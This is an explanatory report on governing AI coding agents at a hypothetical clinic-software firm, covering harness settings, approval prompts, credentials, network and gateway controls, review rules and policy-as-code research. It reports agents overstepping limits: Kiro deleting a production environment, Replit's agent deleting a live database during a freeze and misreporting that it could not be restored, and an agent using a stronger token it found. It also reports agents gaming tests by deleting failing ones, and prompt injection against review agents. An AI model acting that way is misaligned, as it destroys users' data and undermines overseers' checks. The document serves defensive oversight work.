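| Order of sources | Server, operating-system policy, file, Windows user registry | Cloud service, macOS device management, system file |
| Control over approvals | Keys that disable particular permission modes | A list of permitted approval policies |
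| Control over the sandbox | Keys that make it compulsory and stricter | A list of permitted sandbox modes |
| Command rules | Deny, ask and allow patterns | Rules on how a command begins, each with a decision |
| MCP servers | List of permitted servers | List of permitted servers |
| If a developer's setting conflicts with the policy | The managed value applies | Codex uses the nearest permitted value and tells her |
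| When a new policy arrives | At the next start or the hourly fetch, if it comes from the server | At sign-in, if it comes from the cloud service; after a restart, if it comes from device management |

If an administrator's list of allowed sandbox modes contains only `read-only` and `workspace-write`, a developer cannot select the mode that gives Codex full access to the machine. If her own configuration asks for that mode, Codex falls back to one of the other two, according to *Codex CLI Network Security* (Vaughan, 2026), so she can keep working without breaking the policy. Larkfield might prefer this to a complete stop, but the fallback covers only conflicts with a policy that Codex has already read.

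A list of permitted values also blocks any mode the vendor introduces later until an administrator adds it to the list, whereas a key that disables one named mode does not cover new ones.

Codex policies can vary by machine. In an example from *Codex CLI Enterprise Managed Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026), the default policy limits Codex to reading files, and another rule lets it write on development servers whose names match a pattern. Larkfield could use this to stop agents from changing anything on laptops that hold copies of patient data.

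Command rules in Codex can include an explanation. For example, a rule in OpenAI's sample policy makes Codex ask a person before it starts a shell directly, and gives the reason in a sentence. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the administrator's network rules can restrict outgoing traffic but cannot turn on network access where the sandbox keeps it off.

OpenAI applies similar limits to its own staff's use of Codex. According to OpenAI, its policy requires the sandbox, allows expected network destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It also turns on automatic review of approval requests.

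### Approval prompts as a control

When a rule or mode requires a person's decision, the harness prompts the developer. In Claude Code's manual mode, the prompt for a shell command shows the command, a short description such as "Run the test suite", and a note that the command requires approval. The developer can approve it once, approve it and skip the prompt for similar commands in future, switch to auto mode if the prompt offers that, or refuse. If she gives a reason for refusing, the model receives it and continues with the task. Otherwise, the agent usually stops and waits for her.

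When a developer approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves an allow rule in her local settings file, and the rule covers later sessions in the same repository. Claude Code offers this option only if the prompt can show everything the new rule would permit. She can therefore read what she is agreeing to, but one careless click can still replace dozens of later decisions.

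The first lock in the table above, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, makes Claude Code ignore rules in local files, including those that developers have saved from prompts. Claude Code would then prompt repeatedly for the same harmless test command. Unless Larkfield permitted its routine commands centrally, the stricter policy would lead developers to click "Yes" without reading.

An approval prompt also works only if the person has enough information to decide, or knows where to find it. For rule 2, the prompt shows the developer the deletion command but not whether an approved request covers it. She has to check the ticket system, which takes minutes, while clicking to approve takes a second.

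Anthropic's documentation from October 2025 already used the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that repeated approvals can cause. Anthropic's 93% approval rate cannot measure this fatigue because most requests are harmless. How often people approve harmful requests would be a better measure.

Sandboxing reduces permission prompts because the harness can run a command without asking if the operating system limits the damage the command can do. InventiveHQ, a technology website, reports Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut them by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. The figure is second-hand and comes from the vendor's own staff, whose work may differ from Larkfield's.

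As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 developers each answer 40 prompts a day, at ten seconds per prompt. Together they would spend over two hours a day answering 800 prompts. Taken at face value, an 84% reduction would leave 128 prompts, which would take about 21 minutes. If two of the original 800 requests were harmful and both still caused a prompt, the harmful share would rise from one in 400 to one in 64. Each remaining prompt would deserve more attention, and developers might give it more, though no published measurement confirms that they do.

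Automatic approval has two forms with different weaknesses. In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, most commands run without review, and the sandbox limits their effects. A command can still do damage inside the sandbox, such as deleting the invoicing project's files, though the developer can mostly restore them from the repository. In auto mode, the classifier reviews actions and can approve ones outside the sandbox, such as a change to a remote system, where a mistake may be impossible to reverse.

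An administrator can reserve prompts for the few actions that need human approval. An ask rule with a pattern, such as `Bash(git push *)`, triggers a prompt even for sandboxed commands and in auto mode. Larkfield could write one for the script that releases changes to production, and let tests and builds run in the sandbox without prompts.

Approval prompts do not help when nobody is there to answer them. For an agent that runs overnight, Larkfield could use `dontAsk` mode, in which Claude Code refuses any tool call that would have needed approval. The administrator then has to permit in advance everything the task requires, and the agent may stop halfway if a permission is missing.

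## What can be enforced outside the coding agent?

Settings in Claude Code or Codex apply only to that product, and a developer who administers her own laptop can change some of them. Larkfield can also put controls on the systems an agent connects to, such as the company network, the code host and the production database. These controls apply whether an agent, a script or the developer herself sends the request. The fix for the failing invoicing test goes through most of these controls on its way to production, starting with those on the agent's account.

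### The agent's account and credentials

An agent that works under the developer's account has all her rights. OWASP, a software security non-profit, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that such an agent, if hijacked, can do as much damage as an attacker who controls her computer. Larkfield can instead give the agent its own account with only the rights its task needs, a principle known as least privilege. For the invoicing fix, the account might let the agent read the project, push changes to a separate branch and query a test database. The account would have no rights in production, so the production database would reject any delete command the agent sent under it.

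OWASP also recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the current task. When the developer starts the agent, a company server could check her login and issue a token that lasts an hour and identifies both her and the agent. The code host and the test database would then check the token on every request.

This arrangement fails if the agent can still reach the developer's own keys. In Dhuri's experiment, one agent used a more powerful token that it found in a project file, and developers' laptops often hold several such keys. The agent is safer on a separate machine or in a container that doesn't hold the developer's keys. For agents in the cloud, GitHub recommends a fresh virtual machine for each job, so that no credentials carry over to the next one. According to its undated guidance on governing agents, limiting the token in the workflow that prepares the machine does not limit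 what the agent does afterwards.

A server that checks credentials receives the account and the requested operation, but not the reason for it. If the agent may delete test bookings, the server will also let it delete the wrong ones. Expiring credentials do not prevent this, because a deletion takes seconds. Narrow permissions also interrupt work whenever the agent needs one that nobody has granted.

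### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage involving its own coding agent, Kiro. Amazon and the press disagree about the agent's part in it. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026), engineers let Kiro change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers did not need the usual second approval. They also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

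Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access rights), and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer enquiries. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

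Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". However, the newspaper quotes an earlier Amazon comment that "in both instances, this was user error", along with Amazon's assurance that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted the environment.

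The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, and Amazon sells Kiro, so neither account is enough to establish who was to blame. But both describe an engineer whose access was too broad, and a narrower role would probably have prevented the outage whichever account is correct. Amazon responded with safeguards including mandatory peer review for production access and, according to the Financial Times, staff training.

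In a later account from a Kiro team, *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) describes a much narrower arrangement in which an agent investigates alarms on Kiro's live service through read-only AWS accounts. After one night-time alarm, the agent posted a diagnosis within 14 minutes, and the engineer on call decided what to do next. Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and the team can put checks on the rest. Somarouthu is writing about Amazon's own product, and an agent that repairs code would need more write permissions than one that investigates alarms. Read-only access also cannot enforce rule 4, on customers' personal data, because the agent can break that rule by reading.

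### Network limits

A firewall on the company network checks the destination of each connection against a list. If Larkfield permits only its code host, its package registry and the approved model vendors, connections to other addresses fail for every program on the laptop, including MCP servers and the agent's own web tools, which Claude Code's sandbox does not cover.

The firewall can usually check where data is going and how much is sent, but not what it contains, because most connections are encrypted. An agent following malicious instructions could therefore still send patients' data to a permitted address, for example by pushing it to a public project on the same code host. The firewall also doesn't cover a developer working from home unless her laptop sends its traffic through the company's network.

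### Gateways for model and MCP traffic

A gateway is a server between the agents and the services they use. Larkfield could route every model request through a gateway that holds the vendor's key, so that laptops do not need it. The gateway receives the full prompt, including any database output the harness has added. It can refuse unapproved models, as rule 6 requires, and search prompts for personal data before they leave the company.

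Searching for personal data works well for patterns such as insurance numbers and less well for ordinary text. A sentence about a patient's root canal may identify her without naming her. A gateway that stores complete prompts for later inspection also creates a risk under rule 4, because its log will contain personal data.

A gateway for MCP traffic receives the name of each tool and the values the agent passes to it, so Larkfield could permit a tool that reads tickets and refuse one that closes them. The gateway can also compare a tool's description with the approved version. OWASP recommends this because the operator of an MCP server can change what a tool does after a company has approved it. A gateway does not receive shell commands or calls to MCP servers that run on the laptop.

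Neither kind of gateway works unless the network blocks direct access to the same services. A central list of approved names is an even weaker control. GitHub lets companies restrict Copilot to MCP servers from an approved registry, but warns that the check compares only server names, that people can bypass it, and that it does not apply to Copilot's cloud agent. GitHub advises companies to treat the check as a signal and to require review of any change to a repository's MCP configuration files.

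### Package registries and rule 3

An approved registry and a network limit together enforce most of rule 3. When the invoicing test fails because a package is missing, the steps are as follows:

1. The agent requests an installation. The laptop's configuration points to Larkfield's registry, although the agent can name a different one in its command.
2. If the command names a public registry, the network blocks the connection.
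3. If the command uses Larkfield's registry and the package is not there, the installation fails.
4. The developer opens a ticket, and a security engineer checks the package before adding it to the registry.

The fourth step matters more for agents than for people, because models sometimes suggest packages that do not exist. OWASP warns that attackers look for these invented names and publish malicious packages under them. If a registry contains only checked packages, requesting an invented name returns an error.

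Some companies instead run a registry that fetches any missing package from the public one and keeps a copy. That is convenient, but the agent would receive the attacker's package from an approved address. Larkfield could reduce this risk by blocking recently published packages. OWASP recommends a minimum age and treats packages less than 30 days old as suspicious.

GitHub's firewall for Copilot's cloud agent is on by default, but by default it also allows GitHub's recommended list of addresses, which includes the public package registries. The firewall would therefore not enforce Larkfield's rule 3 until an administrator replaced the list. Administrators can apply the firewall to all of an organisation's repositories so that individual teams cannot switch it off.

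A registry receives only the name and version of a package. It cannot detect a malicious change that the security engineer overlooked, or code that the agent copies into the project as ordinary text.

### Secret scanning at push and rule 1

Commits stay on the developer's laptop until she or the agent pushes them to the code host. The push is a good point to enforce rule 1, on secrets, because the host can inspect the commits on a server that the agent cannot change.

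Suppose the agent commits a test file containing the test database's password, removes the password in a second commit, and pushes both. The first commit still contains the password, so the scanner has to read every new commit in the push, not only the latest version of the file. If it finds the password, the code host refuses the push, and someone has to rebuild the commits without it.

The refusal keeps the password out of the shared repository, but others may already have received it. If the agent found the password in a settings file, the harness has already sent it to the model's vendor as part of the prompt. Larkfield should therefore consider changing the password even after a refusal.

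Some scanners miss disguised passwords, raise false alarms, and let the person who pushes code override a block. An agent working under that person's account could override it too, so Larkfield should reserve overrides for a security engineer.

### Independent review and rule 5

A branch rule is a setting on the code host that blocks merges into a branch until the changes meet certain conditions. For rule 5, Larkfield could require one approval from an account other than the one that submitted the change. Whether this is enough depends on which accounts the agent and the reviewer use.

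| Account that submitted the change | Account that approved it | Result of the branch rule | What Larkfield's rule 5 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's, used by her agent | The developer's | Refuses | Refuse |
| The agent's own | The developer's, who gave it the task | Accepts | Refuse |
| The agent's own | A colleague's | Accepts | Accept |
| The developer's, used by her agent | A colleague's, used by the colleague's agent | Accepts | Refuse, because no second person has reviewed it |

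The second row shows why Larkfield also has to compare the approver with the person responsible for the agent's account. GitHub's guidance describes the person who started the agent as a co-author and first reviewer, which fits Larkfield's definition, although an auditor may disagree. The case in the last row is harder to prevent, because the code host cannot tell whether a person or an agent used the colleague's account. An agent can't cause this problem if it has its own account and that account has no right to approve changes.

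The branch rule also has to cancel an approval when new commits arrive, because otherwise an agent could add to the change after the colleague had read it. Administrators can often bypass branch rules, so an agent using an administrator's account may be able to as well.

No branch rule can ensure that reviewers read carefully. OWASP warns that agents often change files outside the requested task, and that reviewers who concentrate on the task miss those changes. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool, only 48% said they always check AI-generated code before committing it, according to TechTarget. A code host can at least require particular reviewers for sensitive files. Larkfield might name a security engineer for its release scripts and for AGENTS.md, since a change to that file affects every later session.

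Some companies may want stricter review for AI-assisted changes. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported such a plan after a series of outages in Amazon's retail business. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon denied that junior and mid-level engineers need this approval and said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Such a rule also requires the company to know which changes are AI-assisted, and developers can leave this out. GitHub's recommendation to apply the same checks and reviews to all changes avoids this problem.

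A branch rule covers only changes that pass through the repository. It would not stop an agent from deleting a cloud environment directly, as Kiro reportedly did. To enforce rule 5 for "every production change", Larkfield also has to require a second person's approval for direct access to production.

### Automated checks before merge

Before a merge, the code host can run tests and security scanners on the proposed change and block the merge if any of them fail. Unlike the agent's own tests on the laptop, these checks run regardless of what the model does. They can reject packages that have known vulnerabilities or come from unapproved sources. Checking the source supports rule 3 by catching packages installed on a computer outside the company network.

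However, the agent can influence the result. OWASP describes agents that make tests pass by deleting the failing ones or changing them to accept the faulty behaviour. If Larkfield's agent deletes the invoicing test, the remaining tests pass and the code host reports no failure. A separate check could flag every deleted test and require a person to approve the deletion.

The checks are defined in files, often in the same repository as the code. An agent could remove a scanner from the list in the same change that the scanner would have rejected. Larkfield can prevent this by requiring a security engineer to approve changes to those files, or by keeping the files where the agent's account cannot write to them.

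Some companies also use a model to review changes before merge. GitHub's sample instructions file for its review agent includes the line "Block merge for security vulnerabilities, exposed secrets, logic errors, and breaking API changes". This rule is advisory because it works only if the agent notices the problem. OWASP also warns that an agent reviewing changes on a company server reads text from whoever submitted them, so a malicious submission could lead it to reveal the company's secrets. The agent should therefore hold as few credentials as possible.

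### Separating development from production

The last control keeps agents away from live systems. Larkfield would run one version of its software for development, with invented patients, and another for its customers. Agents would receive credentials only for the development version, and changes would reach the customer version through review and a release process. An incident on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it to an agent, shows what can happen without this separation.

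In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr, he had ordered a freeze on all changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters. After nine days of work, the agent deleted a live database with 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr had not realised that development and production shared a database.

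Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin blamed an agent that "ignores all orders". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the agent had deleted production data and said that this "should never be possible". The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it himself. It also wrote that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

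Masad announced a separation between development and production databases, better ways to restore data, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

The separation has since become a fixed restriction. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, as of late November 2026 the agent can read a copy of the production database but cannot change the database itself. When a user publishes a new version of her app, Replit makes the same structural changes to the production database that the agent made to the development database, such as removing columns. Replit flags changes that could remove data and asks for her approval first, so a deletion can still reach production if she approves it.

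The restriction has limits. Some older apps may still use one database for both purposes, and Replit's tool shows only the databases that Replit manages. If a user adds the password for an outside database, the restriction probably doesn't protect it. For Larkfield, access to the copy would also be a problem under rule 4. Giving the agent only invented patient records would avoid that problem, but the agent may then fail to reproduce a fault that occurs only with real records.

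### Agents that nobody approved

Developers can also install agents that their employer has never examined. According to Help Net Security's *BlueFlag Security adds controls for AI agents working under developer identities*, 83% of organisations run coding agents that nobody formally approved. In more than one in five, an autonomous agent has merged code with no person involved. Most developer accounts that agents use have administrator permissions, so those agents may be able to bypass branch rules.

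These figures come from BlueFlag, which sells software for finding and controlling such agents, and Help Net Security's article gives no sample size. The organisations covered may also differ from the average company. The figures make it plausible that unapproved agents are common, but they don't establish that 83% is accurate.

Controls outside the agent are useful because most of them work even if the organisation doesn't know which agent is running. How much they cover depends on whose computer the agent uses.

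| Control | Unapproved agent on a company laptop | Unapproved agent on a developer's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The agent can use any of the developer's keys that it can reach | The same, if she copies her keys there |
| Network limits | Apply, and can block the agent's vendor | Do not apply to her home connection |
| Gateway | Applies only if the network blocks the direct route | Does not apply |
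| Approved registry | Applies, because the network blocks other registries | A check before merge can still find packages from other sources |
| Secret scan, review and checks before merge | Apply to every push | Apply when she pushes the code |
| Separate production environment | Applies if her own account has no standing access to production | The same |

The first and last rows depend on the developer's rights. If Larkfield restricts its approved agents but lets developers keep permanent access to production, an unapproved agent running under a developer's account has that access too. Larkfield can close this gap by giving developers production access only for a limited time, after a colleague approves it.

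The company can also look for unapproved agents. BlueFlag says its product detects them from their activity in code changes and builds, and through security software on laptops. Searching the repository would miss an agent that only reads code and answers questions, because it leaves no trace there.

### Do these controls act too late?

Many of these controls inspect a change only after the agent has finished its work, when the data may already have left the laptop. OWASP notes that coding assistants send open files, terminal output and project structure to the model's vendor, and these may include credentials or personal data. A check at the code host cannot undo that disclosure. The table shows, for each of Larkfield's rules, when the harm occurs and which control can act first.

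| Rule | When a breach does harm | Outside control that can act before then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secrets | When someone outside obtains a working key | Keeping lasting keys off the agent's machine. The scan at push protects only the repository |
| 2. Deleting production data | When the database carries out the command | An account with no right to delete |
| 3. Packages | When the package first runs its code | The network limit and the approved registry. A check before merge is too late for the laptop |
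| 4. Personal data | When the harness sends the prompt or writes the log | Keeping real patients' data away from the agent, or for prompts a gateway that recognises it |
| 5. Approval | When the change reaches production | The branch rule, and a second approval for direct access |
| 6. Models and MCP servers | When the harness sends them data | The network limit or a gateway |

The objection is therefore correct for rule 4 and partly correct for rules 1 and 3. It does not apply to rule 5, because review before merge happens before the harm that the rule should prevent. A late control can also limit a breach that has already begun. For example, a password that has reached only the model's vendor, which may be bound by a contract, is usually less dangerous than one that is also in a repository every employee can read.

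Short-lived credentials reduce the harm when a leaked key is detected late. Suppose an agent leaks a key and a nightly scan finds it 12 hours later. A key that expires after an hour would have worked for at most one of those hours, while a 90-day key would have worked for all 12. An attacker who acts within minutes could still use either key.

If a patient's treatment history leaks, Larkfield cannot cancel it as it could a key. Rule 4 therefore needs controls that act before the agent reads the data, such as filling the development database with invented patients and giving the agent no access to real ones. For highly sensitive code, OWASP also suggests AI tools that run on the company's own machines, so that prompts never reach a vendor. Larkfield would then have to run the model itself and might have to accept a less capable one.

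## How is a written policy turned into executable checks?

For some of Larkfield's rules, an administrator only has to fill in a list, such as the addresses an agent may reach. Rule 2, on deleting production data, takes more work because a program has to find the approved request and compare it with the command. Policy as code means writing such rules in a formal language and having a program evaluate them. Much of the work is deciding what the written rule means, and in 2026 several research groups tried to use a model for parts of this work.

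### Deciding and enforcing separately

Policy as code usually divides the work between two programs. The enforcement point runs where the action happens, for example in a hook or on a server in front of a database. It pauses each request, sends a description of it to the decision point, and allows or blocks it based on the result. The decision point, or policy engine, checks the description against the rules but cannot block anything itself. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* recommends enforcing the rules where the agent calls its tools, so that the engine evaluates each request before the tool runs.

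Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a free policy engine that takes rules in a language called Rego. The enforcement point sends OPA structured data about the request, called the input. OPA evaluates the input against the rules and any other data it has, such as a list of tickets.

Because the rules are separate from the programs that enforce them, one set of rules can cover several agents. According to Resilient Cyber, the company Sondera demonstrated this by translating the tool names of four coding agents into common ones, so the same rules worked for all four. Cupcake (2025), an open-source tool, checks agents' actions against rules written in Rego and can block or change them.

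Sondera wrote its rules in Cedar, a policy language that AWS created. A Cedar policy states who is permitted or forbidden to do what to which resource. It can include conditions, which in AWS's service for agents can refer to the values in a tool call, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. Cedar denies every request that no policy permits, and one matching prohibition overrides all permissions. AWS reports that it has proved both properties mathematically, and has also proved that the order of the policies makes no difference. An administrator therefore cannot accidentally cancel an existing prohibition by adding a permission.

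Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) point out in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. A rule such as "no network connections after reading the customer table" therefore works only if the enforcement point records the read and includes it in later requests.

### Rule 2 in Rego

Suppose Larkfield sets up a relay, a small server that is the only route to the production database. For each database command, the relay sends OPA the kind of operation, the full text of the command, and the person responsible for the account. The ticket system supplies the list of requests. Rule 2 could then look like this:

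```rego
package larkfield.rule2

default allow := false

# Reading and adding records need no request.
allow if input.operation in {"SELECT", "INSERT"}

# Anything else needs an approved request
# for exactly this command.
allow if {
    some request in data.requests
    request.status == "approved"
    request.person == input.person
    request.command == input.command
}
```

The `default` line makes the answer "no" unless at least one `allow` rule applies. A rule applies only if every line inside its braces is true for the same request.

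Suppose the ticket system holds one approved request, which lets a developer named Mira run `DELETE FROM bookings WHERE source = 'test'`. Her agent then sends three commands.

| Command from Mira's agent | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT count(*) FROM bookings` | Allow | The command only reads |
| `DELETE FROM bookings WHERE source = 'test'` | Allow | It matches the approved request |
| `DELETE FROM bookings` | Refuse | No approved request contains this command |

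The third command differs from the second only in its missing condition, but it would delete every booking.

The rule lists harmless operations instead of forbidden ones because a list of forbidden operations would allow a request whose operation was missing. If the rule were `allow if not input.operation in {"DELETE", "DROP"}` and a fault in the relay left out the operation, OPA would treat the missing value as undefined. The comparison would then produce no result, and `not` would turn that into permission to access the database.

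The check also depends on the relay. If the relay labels a command as `SELECT` because it starts with that word, the agent could use the command to call a stored function that deletes records. OPA would allow it, because OPA receives only the label. The relay also has to mark each request as used after the deletion, or one approval would cover any number of repetitions.

### From a sentence to a running check

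The Rego version of rule 2 differs from the written rule in three ways. "Delete" now covers everything except reading and adding, since an update can also destroy data. "An approved request" now means a ticket that contains the exact command. "Production data" now means whatever is behind the relay, which leaves out backups and files in cloud storage. None of these choices is settled by the written rule, so the rule's owner at Larkfield has to accept each one before anyone relies on the code.

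The three commands in the table can become automatic tests, which OPA runs with `opa test`. *Codex CLI for Policy-as-Code* (2026) pairs each policy with one example that should pass and one that should fail, and runs the tests on every proposed change. Codex's own command rules can also include such examples. In *Policy-as-Code for Coding Agents*, a rule against privileged Docker containers lists one command it must match and one it must not, and an administrator can check the rule without starting an agent. For rule 2, Larkfield should also test a request that belongs to someone else, one still waiting for approval, and one with a missing field.

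Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Larkfield can find others by running the same rule in log-only mode, in which the relay records OPA's decision but lets every command through. The existing block on deletions by agents' accounts has to stay in place during this period, so the log shows how the check would treat developers' own deletions.

In a hypothetical example, the relay handles 6,000 commands in four weeks, and OPA would have refused 40 of them. A security engineer examines all 40 and finds that four had no approval. The other 36 had one, but the command in the ticket differed from the actual command by a space or a line break.

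| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of legitimate commands wrongly refused | 36 of 5,996 | 0.6% |
| Share of refusals that were wrong | 36 of 40 | 90% |

If nine in ten refusals are mistakes, developers will learn to treat a refusal as a fault in the relay, even though the first figure looks harmless. Larkfield could make the relay ignore differences in spacing and repeat the measurement. The engineer should also examine a sample of the allowed commands, because a deletion that the check missed would not be among the 40 refusals.

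Replaying recorded agent runs through the new rules is a faster way to get such figures. Mondl and colleagues at Sondera did this for agents that handle hospital records. Their system had translated a policy of 88 written rules into Cedar, whereas earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. In tasks with no attempt to manipulate the agent, the Cedar rules would have blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record.

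Mondl and colleagues take the high rate to mean that their rules cover more of the policy. But it could also mean the rules are too strict for normal work, and they did not measure whether agents could still finish their tasks. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before writing. These rules had never refused the recorded agents, some of which might have complied after a refusal. At Larkfield, a result like this would be a reason to keep the check in log-only mode and examine the refusals one by one.

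Once wrongful refusals are rare enough, Larkfield can turn on blocking for one team, watch how its agents react, and then extend it to the other teams. Each refusal should include a reason, so that the agent does not try other ways to delete the records. For example, a Codex hook that denies a tool call can return a reason, and the relay could similarly reply "No approved request contains this command. Ask the developer to open one."

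### Exceptions that end by themselves

Some legitimate work will never fit the rule. Larkfield runs a nightly job that deletes old login sessions from the production database, and nobody wants to approve it every evening. An exception can be part of the policy:

```rego
allow if {
    some exception in data.exceptions
    exception.owner != ""
    exception.person == input.person
    exception.command == input.command
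    time.parse_rfc3339_ns(exception.expires) > time.now_ns()
}
```

Each exception covers one command for one responsible person. It takes effect only if it has an owner, who answers for it, and an expiry date. If the owner has not renewed it by that date, the nightly job fails, so Larkfield should warn the owner a few weeks earlier. The list of exceptions must be stored where agents' accounts cannot write to it.

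When an exception expires, somebody has to ask whether it is still necessary. If Larkfield renews the same exception every quarter, the rule is probably wrong, and it should change the rule and its text.

### Keeping the text and the code in step

After a year, the sentence in AGENTS.md and the Rego file may no longer match, because people edit them separately. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that addresses one side of this problem, edits to the sentence. It stores each check with its source sentence and an identifier calculated from that sentence and its headings. If someone edits the sentence, the identifier changes, and the system generates a new check for that sentence only.

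Larkfield could do something similar without a model. Its code host could reject a change to the text of rule 2 unless the same change updates the Rego file or a security engineer confirms that the code still fits. Changes to the Rego file should likewise require an update to the text or the same confirmation, because an engineer who fixes a wrongful refusal by loosening the code may leave the old text in place. The written policy would then describe a protection that the relay no longer provides. Code that is stricter than the text does less harm, though agents would encounter refusals that their instructions do not mention.

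### Checks generated from an instructions file

ContextCov splits the instructions file at its headings, and a model rewrites each instruction so that it makes sense alone. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. ContextCov then sorts the instructions by the kind of check they need, and a coding agent writes the checks. Some intercept shell commands, some search the code for forbidden patterns, and others examine dependencies between parts of a program. A model judges design rules that no fixed condition can express, and its verdict produces only a warning.

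Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model wrote instruction files from the projects' existing documentation, and ContextCov generated 788 checks from them. The checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in the existing code. People examined 384 of these and judged 82.8% to be real.

An agent then attempted each task in three ways: with the instructions file alone, with a second model that criticised its work, and with feedback from the generated checks.

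| | Final code passed all checks | Task solved | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions file alone | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 seconds |
| With a model as critic | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 seconds |
| With generated checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 seconds |

The first column favours ContextCov, because the checks that guided the agent also measured the result. If a check encoded an instruction wrongly, an agent that followed the check still counted as compliant. The task results do not have this problem, since they come from the benchmark's own tests. The improvement in those results is small, and Sharma did not correct its statistical significance for the three comparisons, but it at least suggests that the checks did not stop the agent from working.

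Some wrong flags arise by design, because Sharma chose the strict reading of unclear instructions. For example, "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers everywhere in the project, although the person who wrote it may have meant only one folder. Sharma argues that a wrong block at least prompts someone to clarify the instruction. The system assumes a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes, and Sharma does not offer it as protection against an attacker.

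### From access rules to Rego

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a system that turns written rules about who may do what into Rego code. A model finds these rules in a text and splits compound sentences, so that a sentence letting nurses read prescriptions but not change them becomes two rules. For each rule, the model extracts the decision, the person, the action, the resource, and any condition or purpose. A program can compare these with the organisation's list of valid values and stops if an essential part is missing. The model then writes the code, and other programs check its style, compile it and test it.

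The system accepted 389 of 485 access rules from an existing collection and set the other 96 aside as ambiguous. Of the accepted rules, 371 produced code that compiled. In the tests, 82.2% of these correctly allowed a request that the rule permits, and 98.9% correctly refused a request that it does not.

The second figure can overstate how well the code works, because code that refuses everything would score 100%. Of the 485 original rules, 305 (63%) ended as code that allowed what it should. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute the failures mainly to faulty tests for complicated rules, not to faulty code. They did not compare the finished code with correct versions written independently, which would have settled whether the code was at fault.

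A passing test is also weaker evidence here than usual, because the system derives both the code and the tests from the same reading of the sentence. If the model takes "staff" to include contractors, the code will admit contractors and the test will still pass. The authors plan to separate the two steps, perhaps by having a person write the tests. They also warn that two runs on the same sentence can produce different code, so Larkfield would have to review and store one version instead of regenerating it each time.

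### Formal verification against a reviewed target

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, try to catch such misreadings before any executable policy exists. Their system breaks the text into small conditions, each covering one sentence. A person or a model reviews each condition in plain English beside its sentence and approves or rejects it. The system then uses the approved conditions to calculate a floor, which contains requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling, which limits what it may allow. For rule 2, the floor would include a deletion that matches an approved request, and the ceiling would exclude all other deletions.

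A model writes the Cedar policy only after this step. Cedar's analysis tool translates the policy and the boundaries into logical formulas and compares them over every possible request, whereas tests cover only a sample. If the policy allows something outside the ceiling, the tool returns an example of such a request, and the system tells the model to tighten the policy. If the policy refuses something inside the floor, the system tells the model to loosen it. The boundaries stay fixed, so the model cannot weaken them to pass a check. If the system finds no valid policy within 20 attempts, it returns none.

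With the boundaries supplied in advance, the system found a valid policy for all 221 tasks in the paper's own benchmark. A harder test used 200 written requirements, each with a correct policy compiled by a separate program. The system's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one in 178 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote policies directly.

In 19 of the remaining cases, the system's policy passed every check, but the approved conditions were wrong. In 17 of these, the floor required the policy to allow requests that the correct policy would refuse. Such errors are harder to notice than wrongful blocks because people rarely complain about having too much access. The test requirements were clearer than real ones because a model wrote them from structured specifications, and the evaluation did not include human reviewers.

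When AutoCedar worked from requirements documents for three real systems, it also had to choose its own vocabulary. That vocabulary could not express 46 of the 316 test requests, about one in seven. The resulting policies decided 268 of the other 270 correctly.

### Who has to review the result

Vatsa and colleagues give an example of an error that no later check can find. Their sample text lets band members download tracks from a musician's new album. If the vocabulary records only that a user is a band member, members of any band can download the tracks. Somebody has to notice that the vocabulary should also record which band.

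Larkfield's Rego rule has the same kind of gap. It requires the status "approved" but doesn't require the approver to be someone other than the person who opened the request. The three test commands still give the expected results if Mira can approve her own ticket. A reviewer who reads only the code may well miss this, but the person who wrote rule 2 would probably see it at once if asked who may approve.

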